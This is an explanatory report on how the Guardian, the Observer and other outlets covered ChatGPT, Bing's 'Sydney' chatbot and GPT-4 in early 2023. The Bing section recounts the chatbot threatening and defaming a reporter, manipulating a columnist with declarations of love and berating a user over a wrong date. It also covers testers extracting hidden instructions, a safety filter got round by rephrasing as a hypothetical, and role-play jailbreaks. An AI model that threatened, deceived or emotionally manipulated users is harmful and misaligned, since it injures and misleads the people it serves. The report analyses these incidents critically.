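# The Guardian and Observer on ChatGPT, Bing's "Sydney" and GPT-4, January to mid-March 2023

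## The two newspapers and the arrival of ChatGPT

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper. In early 2023 it shared an owner and a website with the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and an open letter called for a pause in AI development in late March 2023. In the four months between, both papers had to explain generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other material on request) to many readers who had never used it. This report examines which dangers the papers presented to their readers, and how prominently.

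The Observer dates from 1791 and is the oldest Sunday newspaper in the world. The Guardian began in Manchester in 1821. Guardian Media Group bought the Observer in 1993. The Scott Trust owns the whole group and exists to keep the Guardian free of commercial and political interference. It appoints the Guardian's editor and by policy stays out of the editor's decisions. Both papers are on the liberal centre-left. ABC News (2024) reported in *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold* that the trust had sold the Observer to Tortoise Media. Tortoise took it over in April 2025. In early 2023 the Guardian's website carried the Observer's articles, so a bibliography may well list an Observer column under "The Guardian".

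News reports in both papers describe events and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. Columns are signed and argue the writer's own view, which the editor may think is wrong. Only editorials, which British journalists call leaders and which are usually unsigned, give the newspaper's own position. An alarming headline over a column is therefore evidence of the columnist's view, or of a sub-editor's interpretation of it, but only weak evidence of the newspaper's position.

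The information below about the two papers comes from studies that sampled them, bibliographies that list their articles, and other outlets' accounts of the same events, not from the articles themselves. Some articles appear only as a headline and a date because bibliography entries give little else.

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

ChatGPT answers typed requests in prose. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write a reply, the model takes the conversation so far and gives each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Nick Diakopoulos, who teaches communication and computer science at Northwestern University, described this to the Columbia Journalism Review, an American magazine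 about the press, as "literally just walking down the line statistically". His description of the loop is fair but leaves out a further stage of training, in which OpenAI used people's ratings of sample answers to steer the model towards helpful ones.

No step in the loop looks up facts. A false sentence that resembles what people usually write can be as probable a continuation as a true one, and the prose around it will be just as smooth. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. In April 2023, soon after the period covered here, the Guardian announced that ChatGPT had been citing Guardian articles that never existed, as InsideHook reported in *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"*. A model can easily produce such references because they follow a simple pattern of a reporter's name, a likely headline and a date.

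The main events ran as follows.

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and more than a million people use it within days.
- **Early February 2023:** ChatGPT passes 100 million users. Google announces a rival, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft adds a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dates its open letter. Newspapers report it widely a week later.

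The signatories of that letter (the "pause letter") asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not do so, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They wanted the pause used to develop shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing compliance. Their reasons included present harms, such as propaganda and lost jobs, and existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

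The letter is a natural end point because it changed what counted as news. Once well-known researchers and business leaders had signed it, an editor could cover the fear of losing control of AI by reporting that they had signed. Before then, a reporter or columnist had to raise the subject unprompted or find somebody who would. Coverage up to mid-March is therefore a better guide to what journalists themselves thought readers should worry about.

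### January: essays, exams and hype

The media noticed ChatGPT early, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but online news about it only really picked up in January and February 2023, around the time that BuzzFeed said it would use the tool to make content and Microsoft and Google released their chatbots. Television stations began running stories almost daily in the same weeks. The magazine used Media Cloud, a database of online news, and an archive of television broadcasts, and the channels it compared are American. It is a safe inference that coverage in British newspapers followed the same timing.

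British journalists were also not yet calling the technology "generative AI". For *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) searched a database of regional and national UK newspapers for the phrase and its variants in headlines and opening lines. The earliest article in her sample of 240 appeared on 13 March 2023. A search for the phrase will therefore miss almost all coverage from January, when journalists wrote "ChatGPT", "chatbot" or just "AI".

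In January, people worried most about student essays. Fraser-Krauss, in *Heidi Fraser-Krauss argues that ChatGPT is not as bad—or as good*, noted that the many column inches since the launch had put a "big focus" on the challenge to education and research. Sullivan, Kelly and McLaughlan (2023) studied this coverage most closely, in *ChatGPT in higher education*. In February 2023 they collected 100 news articles from Australia, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom and coded them by theme. Nearly nine in ten raised cheating or academic integrity. Sixty-two mentioned universities changing courses or assignments to make them harder for ChatGPT, and half warned that it makes errors. Eighteen articles cited institutions that had banned ChatGPT, 10 cited institutions that allowed it, and 22 described universities that had yet to decide.

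Sullivan and colleagues selected articles that discussed ChatGPT in relation to academic integrity, teaching responses or university policy, so cheating was bound to be the most common theme. Their counts show how the press covered the education story, but not how large that story was compared with others. The coverage was less sensational than the topic suggests. The software they used to score tone found 1,034 negative passages and 912 positive ones, and every article contained some of each. University staff spoke in 79 of the articles and students in only 30.

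Sullivan and colleagues cite two Guardian articles, both January news reports about universities. The first, of 14 January, has a headline about UK lecturers being urged to review assessments amid concern over a new tool. They quote its reassurances that a wholesale return to exams "was not the answer" and that a ban would be "neither feasible nor advisable". The second, published in the paper's Australian pages on 17 January, is about a lecturer who had detected the use of bots in a fifth of assessments. The study's introduction attributes this finding to "some academics" rather than to one lecturer. Two articles are too few to characterise the Guardian's coverage, but they fit the wider pattern of treating the danger as immediate and practical, and as something for an institution to manage.

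American cable channels also covered ChatGPT's effect on work, and one headline quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review described a "scarily intelligent robot" that could do the reader's job better. Of the education articles, 24 mentioned the workplace, mostly in passing, and instead gave it as a reason to let students use the tool, since they would need it at work. Coverage treated false information chiefly as a flaw in the product, which students should not trust because it invented things. The related but more political worry, that people would use the chatbot to flood public debate with falsehoods, is much harder for readers to imagine.

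Critics of the coverage objected to hype at least as much as to fear. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporting on new technology tends to split between predictions of apocalypse, for some industry or for democracy, and promises of utopia, then settles down after some months. Subramaniam Vincent of Santa Clara University blamed a habit of letting companies' claims lead the story. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, blamed economic pressure, which leads understaffed newsrooms to chase web traffic and cover every angle, including sensational ones. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025), a close reading of education coverage in Britain's *The Economist* and Canada's *The Globe and Mail*, connects hype with the coverage of cheating. In its account, astonishment at what ChatGPT could do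 replaced critical assessment and made teachers look obsolete.

The complaint may be exaggerated. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which found the reporting more critical than the usual accusation of hype implies. The examples of alarmism in the Columbia Journalism Review are poor evidence about January because they are drawn from about six months. One is about Bing's chatbot, from February, and another is about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings made news in May.

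### The argument over moral panic

Some observers thought the reaction to ChatGPT resembled earlier moral panics. In sociology, a moral panic is a period of intense and mostly hostile public argument about a group or thing. The standard account gives it five features: growing concern, hostility towards the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat, exaggeration of it, and a sudden onset. The psychologist Amy Orben has added a cycle for technologies, in which each new device sets off a panic, politicians pass the concern to researchers, the researchers start from scratch, and the next device arrives before they have finished.

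On 1 May 2023, Grady and Castro (2023) applied a similar cycle to generative AI in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and concluded that lawmakers should hold off on rules aimed at the technology. Their evidence comes from earlier panics. Victorian newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides, and papers in the 1920s blamed jazz for murder. In each case, they argue, alarmists started the fear, journalists spread it to attract readers, and the public eventually got used to the new thing.

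The history is entertaining, and some of it is a real warning to journalists, but it is incomplete as an argument about 2023. Calling a reaction a panic implies that the threat is smaller than people believe, and somebody has to measure the threat to know that. We can learn very little about language models from the fact that jazz did not cause murders. There was at least a rough measurement of cheating, the worry of January. Sullivan and colleagues cite a survey that month of more than a thousand university students, in which about a third had used ChatGPT for written assessments and three-quarters of those thought it was cheating. The survey may be crude, but it suggests that the problem was real.

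*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) cites John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, as one of several writers who had identified ChatGPT as a possible focus of the next such panic. The column in its bibliography, "Misplaced fears of an 'evil' ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done", dates from 4 March 2023, so it is not evidence about January. If the headline is fair to the column, Naughton was warning readers about a different danger rather than reassuring them.

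Dubèl and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, tested the panic idea on Dutch news and the Dutch public. They gathered 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven news titles published between January and October 2023. Software translated each sentence containing the name into English and classed it as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. If one of ten sentences was positive and four were negative, the score would be −0.3. On a test set of 100 sentences, the software's classifications agreed reasonably well with a human coder's. The researchers also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults in four rounds over the same months, with 1,212 usable respondents in the first and 750 in the last. They then estimated how much ChatGPT news each person was likely to have seen in the four weeks before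 each round, and the tone of that news.

Attention to ChatGPT rose for a while and then declined. The average tone of coverage stayed flat, and the share of negative sentences fell as neutral ones took their place. The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT climbed from 56 to 88 per cent, and heavier news readers tended to learn of it sooner. Respondents' opinions of ChatGPT did not become more negative, and the tone of what they read had no detectable effect on those opinions. In a panic, coverage should have increased and become more negative, and so should the audience's opinions. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may threaten skilled workers more than the children whom earlier panics were about, that journalists and governments may have learned to react more calmly, or that the panic had not come yet.

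Respondents who knew of ChatGPT rated whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7). The average was 3.58 in January and February, before the pause letter, fell to 3.32 in March and April, and was back at 3.59 by the autumn. Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend towards more positive views. But their model predicts each answer from the same person's previous one, so the first round serves only as a starting point and the trend they report is the rise from the spring dip. The dip coincided with GPT-4 and the pause letter, but it may also reflect the large number of people who had only just heard of ChatGPT. In every round the average was slightly on the pessimistic side of the scale's midpoint.

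The study also has limitations. It scored only sentences that name ChatGPT, so it missed dread about "AI" in general. Because it starts in January 2023, it cannot compare coverage before and after the launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) does make that comparison, and reports a massive increase in AI news and a shift towards "a more cautious and even alarmist stance". The two results are compatible if the tone darkened when ChatGPT arrived and then stayed the same, since a study starting in January would then find no change. Neither result applies directly to the Guardian or the Observer, because Dutch newspapers may differ from British ones.

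There was less sign of alarm on Twitter than in the press. Heaton, Clos and colleagues (2024), in *The ChatGPT bot is causing panic now*, analysed 88,058 tweets about ChatGPT from November 2022 to March 2023 to see whether the panic had spread there, and found the sentiment mostly positive. Early users of a chatbot tend to view it favourably, and cryptocurrency was among the main topics, so some of the positive tweets were probably promotional.

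More recently, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) accepts that some fears about AI outrun the evidence, but argues that the anxiety doesn't fit the classical pattern, in which outside authorities or a conservative establishment raise the alarm. People did not have to be conservative to sign the pause letter, and many of its signatories worked on AI.

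## Bing's chatbot in February 2023

In January people worried mostly about how students and others would use ChatGPT, but in February the concern shifted to how a chatbot might affect its users. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and within ten days it had scolded a filmgoer, compared a reporter to Hitler and urged a columnist to leave his wife.

### From launch to limits

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February. When a user typed a question, Bing ran web searches and a language model from OpenAI wrote an answer with links to its sources. The model was GPT-4, though Microsoft did not confirm this until March. At first only a small group of testers could use the chatbot, and others could join a waiting list. Microsoft promised safeguards against misinformation and harmful content.

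The first complaints were about accuracy. Dmitri Brereton checked the answers in Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that the chatbot had invented many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies. It gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, for example, when the real figure was $2.00. The programmer Simon Willison was baffled that nobody at Microsoft had checked the demonstration beforehand. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, also withdrew one of the supposed errors, because a vacuum cleaner thought to be cordless does come in a corded version.

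Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, reported that a user asked the chatbot when the new Avatar film was showing in Blackpool. The chatbot replied that the film was due on 16 December 2022, that this was in the future, and that today was 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it said the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. "You have not been a good user," it added, and it offered three ways to continue, one of which was to admit the mistake and apologise. The evidence is a set of screenshots from an anonymous Reddit account. Willison thought they looked like a prank but judged them genuine because other testers were posting similar things.

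When Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press (AP), asked the chatbot about its past mistakes, it denied them, threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It also claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. According to the AP's story, which NBC DFW ran as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, one abusive answer vanished within seconds and a "fun fact" about a breakfast cereal mascot replaced it.

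On the evening of 14 February, the *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. The paper published the conversation two days later, and it made the chatbot famous. Roose asked about its rules and what stressed it, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress, and asked it to describe its own. The chatbot listed wishes, including to be free, powerful and alive. When it began to list destructive acts, a safety filter wiped the text from the screen, so Roose asked again as a hypothetical, and the chatbot gave him a list. Later it gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and told Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. He tried to change the subject to films and programming languages, but the chatbot kept returning to love.

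The day after the transcript appeared, Microsoft announced in a post from its *The new Bing & Edge* series that it was limiting testers to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It argued that few would notice, because most people found their answer within five exchanges and only about one conversation in a hundred had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began declining to discuss itself. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six exchanges per conversation and let users choose between a "precise", a "balanced" and a "creative" tone.

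### Why a language model produces such talk

A language model continues whatever text it receives. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing's software assembled that text for each reply from the user's new message, the recent conversation, some search results and a set of hidden instructions from the company. Several testers had tricked the chatbot into revealing those instructions, which described Sydney as informative, positive and "engaging". The instructions made up most of the text at the start of a chat. After two hours, the conversation was far longer than the instructions, and much of it consisted of the model's own earlier replies.

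McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared this to the "Yes, and" rule of improvised comedy, in which an actor accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. On this reading, Roose was the scene partner who offered the premise of a shadow self, praised the chatbot for being honest and vulnerable, and asked for more. McGregor suggests that the safety filter also became part of the scene. Its refusals probably entered the conversation as if the chatbot had written them, and made the replies more cautious for a while, until Roose's further messages outweighed them.

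The transcript supports this well. When Roose guessed that the chatbot's makers were "probably scared that you'll become too powerful and betray them", the chatbot repeated his sentence almost word for word and then expanded on it. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a close reading of the conversation, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg of the University of Bergen point to the moment when Roose asked for the names of the people who had trained the chatbot. It gave Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names of textbook examples, and he asked for their surnames. The chatbot declared its love after Roose told it that he trusted and liked it.

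Roine and colleagues hold that Roose finally got the chatbot to drop the Sydney character by asking for help with buying a rake, which addressed it as a tool. The chatbot replied with a sober guide to rakes. Roose then thanked "Sydney" and remarked that it seemed to want to talk about something else, and it was soon writing that it wanted to love him and be loved. This weakens the claim that the rake request had that effect, but it fits the improvisation reading, since Roose had just addressed the character by name.

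The comparison fits the Blackpool filmgoer's conversation less well. Roine and colleagues think chatbots are even more agreeable than improvisers and answer "yes, and yes", but the chatbot repeatedly contradicted the filmgoer. It could have been continuing an argument, since arguments on internet forums, a common source of training text, tend to get worse. But the comparison would then explain contradiction as well as it explains agreement, so it would not help much in predicting how a chatbot will respond.

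A bigger problem with this explanation is that ChatGPT also works by continuing text, and it had been public since November without producing anything like this range of outbursts. Willison guessed that Bing was different because Microsoft had relied on written instructions, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers. He also suggested that in long chats the instructions dropped out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. In April, Microsoft described the instructions as being included with every message, which counts against his second guess, although the system may have changed by then.

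Microsoft had published an explanation on 15 February, in an earlier post in *The new Bing & Edge*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes mirrored the tone of the person asking. Microsoft said this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it. It also reported that 71 per cent of testers' ratings of the model's answers were positive. The company later called the problem "conversational drift". Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had similarly told Roose that the further a user teased the system down a "hallucinatory path", the further it got from reality.

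This is a fair description of Roose's chat and agrees with McGregor's account, but it doesn't cover the other cases. The AP found that the chatbot became defensive after only a handful of questions, and the filmgoer had begun by asking for cinema times. Search may have contributed to O'Brien's case, because the chatbot could look up news stories about its own mistakes. A model that has to answer accusations against "Bing" as Bing may well respond as an accused person would.

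### Four readings of the danger

Willison wrote mainly about Bing's unreliability as a search tool. He thought a search engine that makes up financial figures was close to the worst possible use of the technology, and that the fault was built into language models and would not be easy to fix. He found the rest "deeply, darkly amusing". Microsoft had prepared for inaccurate answers more than for any other risk. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, told the AP that the company had held back an earlier model because it was not accurate enough for search. Willison's criticism continues January's concern with false information, but applies it to a search engine, where people expect facts.

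Roose and O'Brien were instead disturbed by how well the chatbot imitated a person, even though they knew it was an imitation. O'Brien told the American broadcaster NPR that understanding how the system works "doesn't mean you don't become deeply unsettled" (WHYY, *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, 2023). Roose said he had lost sleep, and compared Sydney to "a moody, manic-depressive teenager". *AI Gossip* (2025) interprets his main worry as emotional manipulation, more than false statements. Some people concluded that the chatbot was sentient, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

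Several experts blamed journalists for encouraging that idea. VentureBeat quoted the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who responded to a *Washington Post* article with "please stop anthropomorphizing these systems!" *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why* gives practical reasons to stop. Believing there is a person behind the text makes abuse from a chatbot hurt more, and may make people more likely to act on a harmful suggestion. It could also divert policy debates towards robot rights.

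The AP's story shows how easily a reporter can treat a chatbot as a person. When Microsoft did not answer questions about Bing's behaviour, the agency put them to Bing and printed the reply, which called the criticism unfair and said the chatbot did not recall the conversation. The chatbot could not speak for Microsoft and had no record of that conversation. *AnthroScore* (2024) scores text by how strongly its wording implies a human rather than a non-human. Headlines about AI scored higher than the abstracts of research papers, and verbs such as "say", "hire" and "fool" raised the score. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* also found news stories presenting chatbots as human-like communicators, a trope it describes as recent.

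The critics are right about the wording, but the worry should still be taken seriously, because what a chatbot writes can harm people who don't believe it has feelings. Roine and colleagues put the Roose chat at the start of a series of cases that by 2025 included lawsuits over users' suicides. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), which is about chatbots and mental health, uses the same chat to argue that risk builds up over a long exchange and that testers who look only at single answers will miss it.

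A third group thought the story was that Microsoft had released its product too early. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the AP it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed the guardrails that worked for ChatGPT, and "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot defamed people and could suggest harming others. He told NPR that Microsoft had not released the product responsibly, given its scale. McGregor, who had explained Sydney as improvisation, also belongs in this group because he urged people to treat everything a chatbot writes as the intentional output of the company in charge of it. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* later complained that a week of stories about Sydney's feelings had spared Microsoft's executives questions about rushing the product out.

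Microsoft argued that only the public could have found the problem. Scott said such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told NPR that there were a handful of bad cases among about a million testers and that the company had no regrets. Before the launch, Microsoft had teams try to provoke harmful answers. It had also tried out a chatbot called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user complained about it on Microsoft's support forum, posting what appeared to be a conversation in which it called the user "irrelevant and doomed". If that post is genuine, a user had reported the problem to Microsoft three months before the launch. Microsoft limited conversation length one day after Roose's transcript came out, and nothing obvious had stopped it from launching with a limit.

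The most alarming reading appeared on 17 February in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot" and Bing the type of system he expected to "become existentially dangerous", though he did not think it was a reason to run for a bunker yet. Engineers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. They then reward polite answers, which in Leahy's view puts a smiling mask on something alien, and an unexpected prompt can knock the mask off. He argued that if companies keep making such systems more capable and connecting them to the internet, a failure like Bing's will eventually matter a great deal. Marvin von Hagen, a German student whom the chatbot had called a threat after he published its instructions,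 was also "scared in the long term".

Narayanan and Leahy agreed that Microsoft had failed to control its product. Narayanan thought the remedy was more care, while Leahy thought nobody yet knew how to fix the problem. ChatGPT's better behaviour supports Narayanan's view, because it shows that a more careful company could have avoided most of the trouble. Leahy could reply that users were also getting round ChatGPT's safeguards, with prompts that told it to play a character without rules. Microsoft's cap on chat length supports his view a little too, because it stopped conversations before they went wrong without changing how the model would respond in a long one. None of this shows that a more capable system would pursue aims of its own. Sydney's threats are poor evidence of that, since a model would also write threats if it were continuing a story about a cornered machine.

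### Traces of the Guardian and the Observer

Very little independent evidence shows how the two British papers handled the episode. One reference list on the Sydney affair has 59 entries, mostly American news sites, Microsoft's own pages and posts on Twitter. It includes two Guardian articles, neither about Bing's chatbot. One, published five days before the Bing launch, reported that ChatGPT had 100 million users, and the other covered Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May. The Guardian may still have covered Sydney, because such lists favour whoever had the story first, and those were mostly American reporters and the testers themselves.

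*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) searched the headlines of ten newspapers, including the Guardian, for "AI anxiety", meaning the presentation of AI as a kind of alien, opaque and independent of humans. This is close to Leahy's picture of AI. But the paper compares headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch, so it can't isolate the reaction to Bing.

The Observer published John Naughton's column on the "evil" ChatGPT about two weeks after Roose's transcript appeared. The fears that the headline calls misplaced may well have come from the Bing affair, since "evil" describes Sydney more naturally than it does a machine that writes student essays.

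## GPT-4 and Sam Altman's warning in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four weeks after Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney. The same day, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on the new model all along. GeekWire quoted Yusuf Mehdi telling users of the Bing preview that they had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". Newspapers had therefore been covering GPT-4 for a month without knowing it. After the release, attention moved to what the model could do and, within three days, to the fears of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

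### What OpenAI claimed

GPT-4 accepted images and text but replied only in text. In demonstrations it described the contents of a fridge and explained an internet meme. OpenAI at first offered image input only through an app for people with impaired sight. ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got the text version, and developers could join a waiting list.

OpenAI's best-known claim was that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which people must pass to practise law in the US. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, had scored in around the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores as 298 and 213 out of 400.

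OpenAI also announced that GPT-4 scored 40 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy, which used questions designed to trip a model up. A model that went from 50 right answers in a hundred to 70 would score 40 per cent higher and still get 30 wrong. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 was also 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

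OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still hallucinated and made reasoning errors, and it advised "great care" where mistakes would have serious consequences. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the model was "still flawed, still limited", as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. By September 2026, Altman was describing models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

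OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says …* that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason and said that safety would become a reason for secrecy as models grew more capable. Outsiders who doubted OpenAI's claims had to test the finished product or look for weaknesses in the company's own account.

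### Doubts about the exams

Kahn noted that machine-learning experts were questioning the exam results within a day. Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised Microsoft's handling of Bing, set out the case with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected that some of the questions had been in GPT-4's training data. A model trained on a test and its answers can score well by reproducing memorised answers.

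Their evidence came from programming puzzles. The engineer Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy puzzles from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried puzzles from different weeks of 2021 and found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy ones published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. OpenAI said most of the model's training data ended in September 2021, so memory explains the pattern much better than skill does.

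OpenAI had checked for this problem by taking three random 50-character strings from each exam question and searching the training data for them. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this check would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. But they conceded in their notes that the bar exam was probably new and written with outside collaborators. Their objection is therefore weak for the bar exam score, which received the most publicity, though it is strong for exam scores in general.

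Another of their objections does apply to the bar exam. The exam rewards knowledge of the subject, which a language model has in abundance, over the practical skills lawyers need in their work. A human who passes has probably acquired those skills along the way, but nobody could assume that GPT-4 had.

The percentile was also doubtful. Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found no official source for it, because the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. It was most likely based on an Illinois chart for people who sat the exam in February. Most of those candidates had failed the previous July, and people who resit tend to score much lower. Martínez estimated that first-time candidates average about 288 points, so GPT-4's 298 was only modestly above average. He placed GPT-4 around the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and slightly below the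 middle of those who passed. On the essays alone, it beat only about 15 per cent of those who passed.

These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve, and Martínez had to infer the curve's width from pass rates in New York. Even so, the choice of comparison group clearly accounts for much of the "90th percentile"
 figure. GPT-4 still did much better than GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. He also reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam. Reports in March that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam were correct, but the claim that it outperformed nine in ten aspiring lawyers relied on a figure that nobody outside OpenAI had checked.

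### The 100 falsehoods

A week after the release, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test that appeared to contradict OpenAI's claims about accuracy. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, took 100 well-known false stories, including conspiracy theories about vaccines and school shootings, and asked ChatGPT to write material promoting each one. It refused 20 of the requests in January, when it ran on GPT-3.5, but none in March, when it ran on GPT-4.

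The new answers were also longer and more convincing. When NewsGuard asked for a Soviet-style message blaming an American laboratory for HIV, GPT-3.5 refused and called the story false. GPT-4 wrote the propaganda, beginning with "Comrades!" Disclaimers appeared in 23 of GPT-4's answers, compared with 51 of GPT-3.5's. OpenAI did not respond to NewsGuard's questions, so NewsGuard put them to the chatbot and printed its answer, as the AP had done with Bing.

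NewsGuard's result conflicts less with OpenAI's than it appears to. OpenAI's 40 per cent figure came from questions with a right answer, while NewsGuard's prompts asked for falsehoods, and one told the chatbot to leave out any evidence against the conspiracy theory. Arvanitis and colleagues also counted an answer as misinformation if it contained a false claim, even when the chatbot went on to debunk it. A model can become both more accurate when asked for facts and more useful to someone seeking falsehoods, possibly because it has become better at following instructions.

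The test does more damage to OpenAI's claims about safety. OpenAI's rules prohibited disinformation, yet GPT-4 refused these prompts less often than the older model did, so the 82 per cent improvement must have come from other kinds of request. NewsGuard chose its prompts to provoke failures, so its figures don't measure how often ordinary users would meet false stories, but they show that a propagandist would have found GPT-4 the better tool. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* pointed out that Microsoft backed both NewsGuard and OpenAI, so NewsGuard had no obvious motive to embarrass OpenAI.

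### What Altman said he feared

On 15 March, the day after the release, Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave an interview to Rebecca Jarvis of the American broadcaster ABC News. Good Morning America published ABC's written account, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), the next day. Altman was "particularly worried" that people would use the models for large-scale disinformation. Because the models were getting better at writing computer code, he also feared their use in cyberattacks.

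Altman expected some jobs to disappear, and worried more about how quickly they would go than how many. He argued that people had adapted to big changes in technology over a couple of generations, but might struggle if this one took less than ten years. He also predicted that other developers would release similar systems without OpenAI's safety limits, and thought society had limited time to decide how to regulate them. NBC Boston highlighted a related worry, that authoritarian governments would build their own.

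Most of these harms are already happening or close to it. Each involves people misusing the technology or failing to adapt to it, and none requires a machine with aims of its own. Altman rejected the idea of such a machine when Jarvis raised it. He told her that GPT-4 "waits for someone to give it an input" and is "a tool that is very much in human control", and that any engineer at OpenAI could switch it off.

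Existential risk did come up in the interview, in an exchange that ABC left out of its written account. The exchange appears in a machine-made transcript hosted by Brigham Young University in Utah. Altman had asked whether people would press a button to stop AI if that meant giving up cures for all diseases. Jarvis asked whether he would press it if there were a 5 per cent chance of the world ending. Altman answered, "I would push a button to slow it down," and said he thought the world would need ways of slowing the technology over time. The pause letter, dated a week later, called for a slowdown of that sort.

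Altman had already expressed this thought on 12 January, when he told investors in San Francisco that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT …*. He seems to have believed that future AI might end humanity but that GPT-4 could not. A journalist who relied on ABC's written account would have found only the second view.

### "A little bit scared"

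The Guardian reported on the interview on 17 March. The headline quoted Altman as saying "We are a little bit scared" and described him as warning of the risks of artificial intelligence. The line beneath mentioned the release of GPT-4 and the need to guard against negative consequences. An archived Twitter post by Braun (2023), a machine-learning researcher who linked to the report that day, preserves both lines.

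Altman's full sentence was that people "should be happy that we are a little bit scared of this". He offered his fear as a reason to trust him, and when Jarvis pressed him he added that if he claimed not to be scared, people should distrust him or be unhappy that he had the job. The Guardian's headline left out this reassurance. That is ordinary newspaper practice, and Fox News' *Tech guru behind ChatGPT 'a little bit scared' of his creation* used the same phrase. But Fox's headline also named a danger, the loss of jobs. The Guardian's named none, so a reader who saw only the headline could have imagined anything from fake news to extinction. This vagueness fits a wider pattern, since *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* describes unexplained references to "AI risks" becoming more common after ChatGPT's launch.

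Braun supplied a different fear. Altman, he wrote, "probably meant scared they could be making a megapile of money".

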